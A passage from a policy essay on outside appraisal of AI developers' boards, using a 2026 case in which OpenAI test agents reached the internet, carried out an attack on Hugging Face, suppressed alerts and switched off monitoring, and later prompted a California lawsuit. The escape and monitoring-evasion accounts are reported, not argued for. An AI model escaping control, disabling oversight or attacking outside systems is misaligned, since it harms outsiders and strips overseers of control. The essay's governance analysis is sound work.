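|---|---|---|
| Every year | The board can't avoid the review or choose its timing | A failure just after a review waits almost a year |
| After an incident | Memories and records are fresh | Reviewers know how things turned out, and the developer may decide what counts as an incident |
| At a major release | Directors have just made an important decision | Dangerous models that stay inside the company escape review |
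| After a change in safety policy | Reviewers can ask who wanted the change and why | Many changes are trivial |

An appraisal timed to a model's release would have missed the worst event of 2026, although a release seems the natural moment for one. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that an unreleased model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. In late September OpenAI also delayed a model over safety concerns. A reviewer would surely want to know how the directors had handled that, but with no release there would have been no appraisal.

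There are too many incidents to review each one separately. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Spending five days on each of 80 cases would take reviewers 400 working days. They could instead start a review immediately only when agents escape in a new way, enter an outsider's system or take control of an important internal one, and review the other incidents together every three months.

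The count may also be incomplete. OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, as California noted in its lawsuit. This is a good reason to keep an annual review that takes place whether or not the company has noticed a problem.

An appraisal that covers changes of policy should also cover changes to the people who carry it out. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Two years earlier, OpenAI had moved the team's head, Aleksander Madry, to work on AI reasoning. A reviewer could find out in a few days who now does the team's work and whether the directors approved the change.

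An appraisal would probably work best as a full review each year, with short checks in between. For each check, two reviewers with ten working days could find out what staff told the board, which commitment applied and what the directors decided, and leave everything else to the annual review.

### Testing the conditions on the Hugging Face attack

In late May 2026, more than a month before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI team noticed agents reaching the open internet. OpenAI later conceded that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to early signals.

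Much of the public discussion concerned what the agents did. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, warn that investigators who concentrate on the models' behaviour, and neglect management's decisions, risk building the company's defence for it. The same goes for the directors' decisions. An appraisal would ask the board:

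- What did staff tell the directors or the safety committee about the agents in late May, and on what date? If they told them nothing, whose job was it to do so?
- Did any director know that OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards for these tests?
- Which written commitment applied, such as the safety framework, an internal policy on closed tests or the promise to consider only the mission?
- What did the directors decide, and what reasons did they record?
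- Did the papers in front of them mention a release date, a competitor or the planned stock market listing?
- What have they changed since, and how do they know that it works?

The answers could change the verdict. If the committee heard about the escapes in May, demanded a repair by a certain date and checked that it was done, the directors may have done their job even though the attack happened. If the committee heard about the escapes but never discussed them, the directors plainly failed to do their job.

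Reviewers would have to judge the team's actions in May by what it knew then, without relying on what happened in July. If the team had seen 40 unusual signals that spring and 39 had led to nothing, the fortieth would have looked much less alarming at the time than it does now. The reviewers should therefore read the whole list of signals before they read the file on the attack.

If the first escape to the internet had triggered a ten-day check on 26 May, the reviewers would have finished in the second week of June, weeks before the attack. They couldn't have stopped the tests, but the committee could have, and its members would have had the facts in writing. If a check had required harm to an outsider first, the reviewers would have started only after the damage was done.

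### What California alleges

California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment "without proper oversight", and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had got out. He also claims that OpenAI had assured the public it ran such tests under strict control.

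California's claims about what OpenAI disclosed matter just as much for an appraisal. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with some public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. It alleges that the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the attorney general's office said the full scope of the problem was unknown because OpenAI hadn't answered its detailed questions.

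OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit seemed to single out one company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had made "an extensive and transparent effort" since the attack, including technical and independent reports and stronger safeguards, and would keep working constructively with the attorney general.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that no court has ruled on the allegations, and that the 80 or so losses of control are cases OpenAI reported itself, not necessarily confirmed cyberattacks. A company can also break its own policies without its directors knowing, so even a complete win for California might not show how well the board had done.

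If California is right about the withheld information, reviewers who depend on a company's goodwill will not learn much, so they need a contract or a law that entitles them to its documents. An appraisal would have helped OpenAI if California is wrong. A dated report by reviewers it hadn't chosen, stating that they had received every document they asked for, would be a much better defence than a spokesman's email.

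### The case for internal audit

*AGI labs need an internal audit function* (2023), by the AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett, proposes a team of employees who continually assess how the company manages risk. The team would report directly to the board and be independent of senior management. Schuett later revised the paper as *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*.

Internal auditors have strong advantages over outside reviewers. They are there every day, know the systems and don't need security clearance from a company wary of outsiders. They could have told the directors about the escapes in May the next morning, while outside reviewers would still have been waiting for access. Schuett also thinks internal auditors could be a contact point for whistleblowers. Most importantly, they would address Toner's complaint that the board wasn't getting the information it needed,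 which an appraisal of the directors would come too late to fix.

Schuett acknowledges that there is little empirical evidence for the benefits, that the team would cost money and slow things down, and that it would be only one of several layers of defence.

If a developer could have only internal audit or outside appraisal of its board, internal audit would probably prevent more accidents. But the auditors report to the board, so if the directors ignore them, nobody outside finds out. The company also pays their salaries. An outside appraisal is much easier where an internal audit team exists, because reviewers can check what the directors did about each of the team's dated reports. Setting up such a team would be a good first goal for a board without one.

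### The case for leaving it to the law

Toner and Tasha McCauley, both former OpenAI directors, argued in 2024 that the company's experiment in self-governance couldn't serve the public without proper regulation, according to Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* (2024). In WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026), Toner adds that the large developers are in a race. She says they will all claim to want to do things properly, but she questions whether the public can trust them when a competitor is close behind.

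On this view, an appraisal is a distraction. Reviewers and courts can both hear each side, but only a court can order a company to change how it tests models, force witnesses to answer under oath and take away profits. By early November, Nguyen and colleagues had already counted inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general and four individual states. A well-drafted law would also bind every developer, including those whose owners would never agree to an appraisal.

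Most of this is right, and a voluntary appraisal can't replace rules about how companies may test dangerous models. But the law is slow, and its fines may be small. California filed its case four months after the attack, and any judgment will come much later. The state is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a judge counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 between them, which OpenAI would barely notice. A judge might count the violations differently, and an order to change its practices would hurt the company far more, but fines alone won't make directors careful.

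States also have mixed motives. The Los Angeles Times cites a report that AI attracted $366 billion of venture capital to California in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. California sued anyway, but another state with as much to lose might not sue.

The bigger gap is that directors can obey the law while reading board papers late, asking no questions and approving whatever the chief executive wants. The law should require the appraisal and leave the judgement to the reviewers. The audits that Illinois requires from 2028 could provide part of this appraisal if the auditors had to examine the board.

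### False comfort

The last objection is that an appraisal could make matters worse by reassuring people. Toner told WBOI that there is no settled science of how to develop AI safely and that the companies are improvising. If she is right, directors can read every paper, answer every warning on time and earn excellent marks from a reviewer, yet still approve something catastrophic. Investors would then worry less, legislators would think the problem was under control, and the company would advertise its score.

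This objection has more force for AI developers than for most charities, because a food bank with a well-run board rarely does serious harm. WilmerHale's review shows how a narrow finding might be taken as a broader endorsement. OpenAI's board published the firm's conclusion about Altman together with an announcement of full confidence in him.

Reviewers can reduce the danger by refusing to give an overall grade. They could sort the board's promises into those it kept, those it broke and those they couldn't check, and print the third list as prominently as the others. They could also say in the first paragraph that they judged the directors, not the safety of the models. Some readers will skip that paragraph, and a company with a good report will still cite it to legislators, so the reviewers should be ready to contradict the company in public.

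An appraisal that can produce bad news is also less comforting than what the public hears now, which comes mostly from the companies themselves. If reviewers visit six developers for three years and never report a broken promise, people should start to doubt the reviewers.
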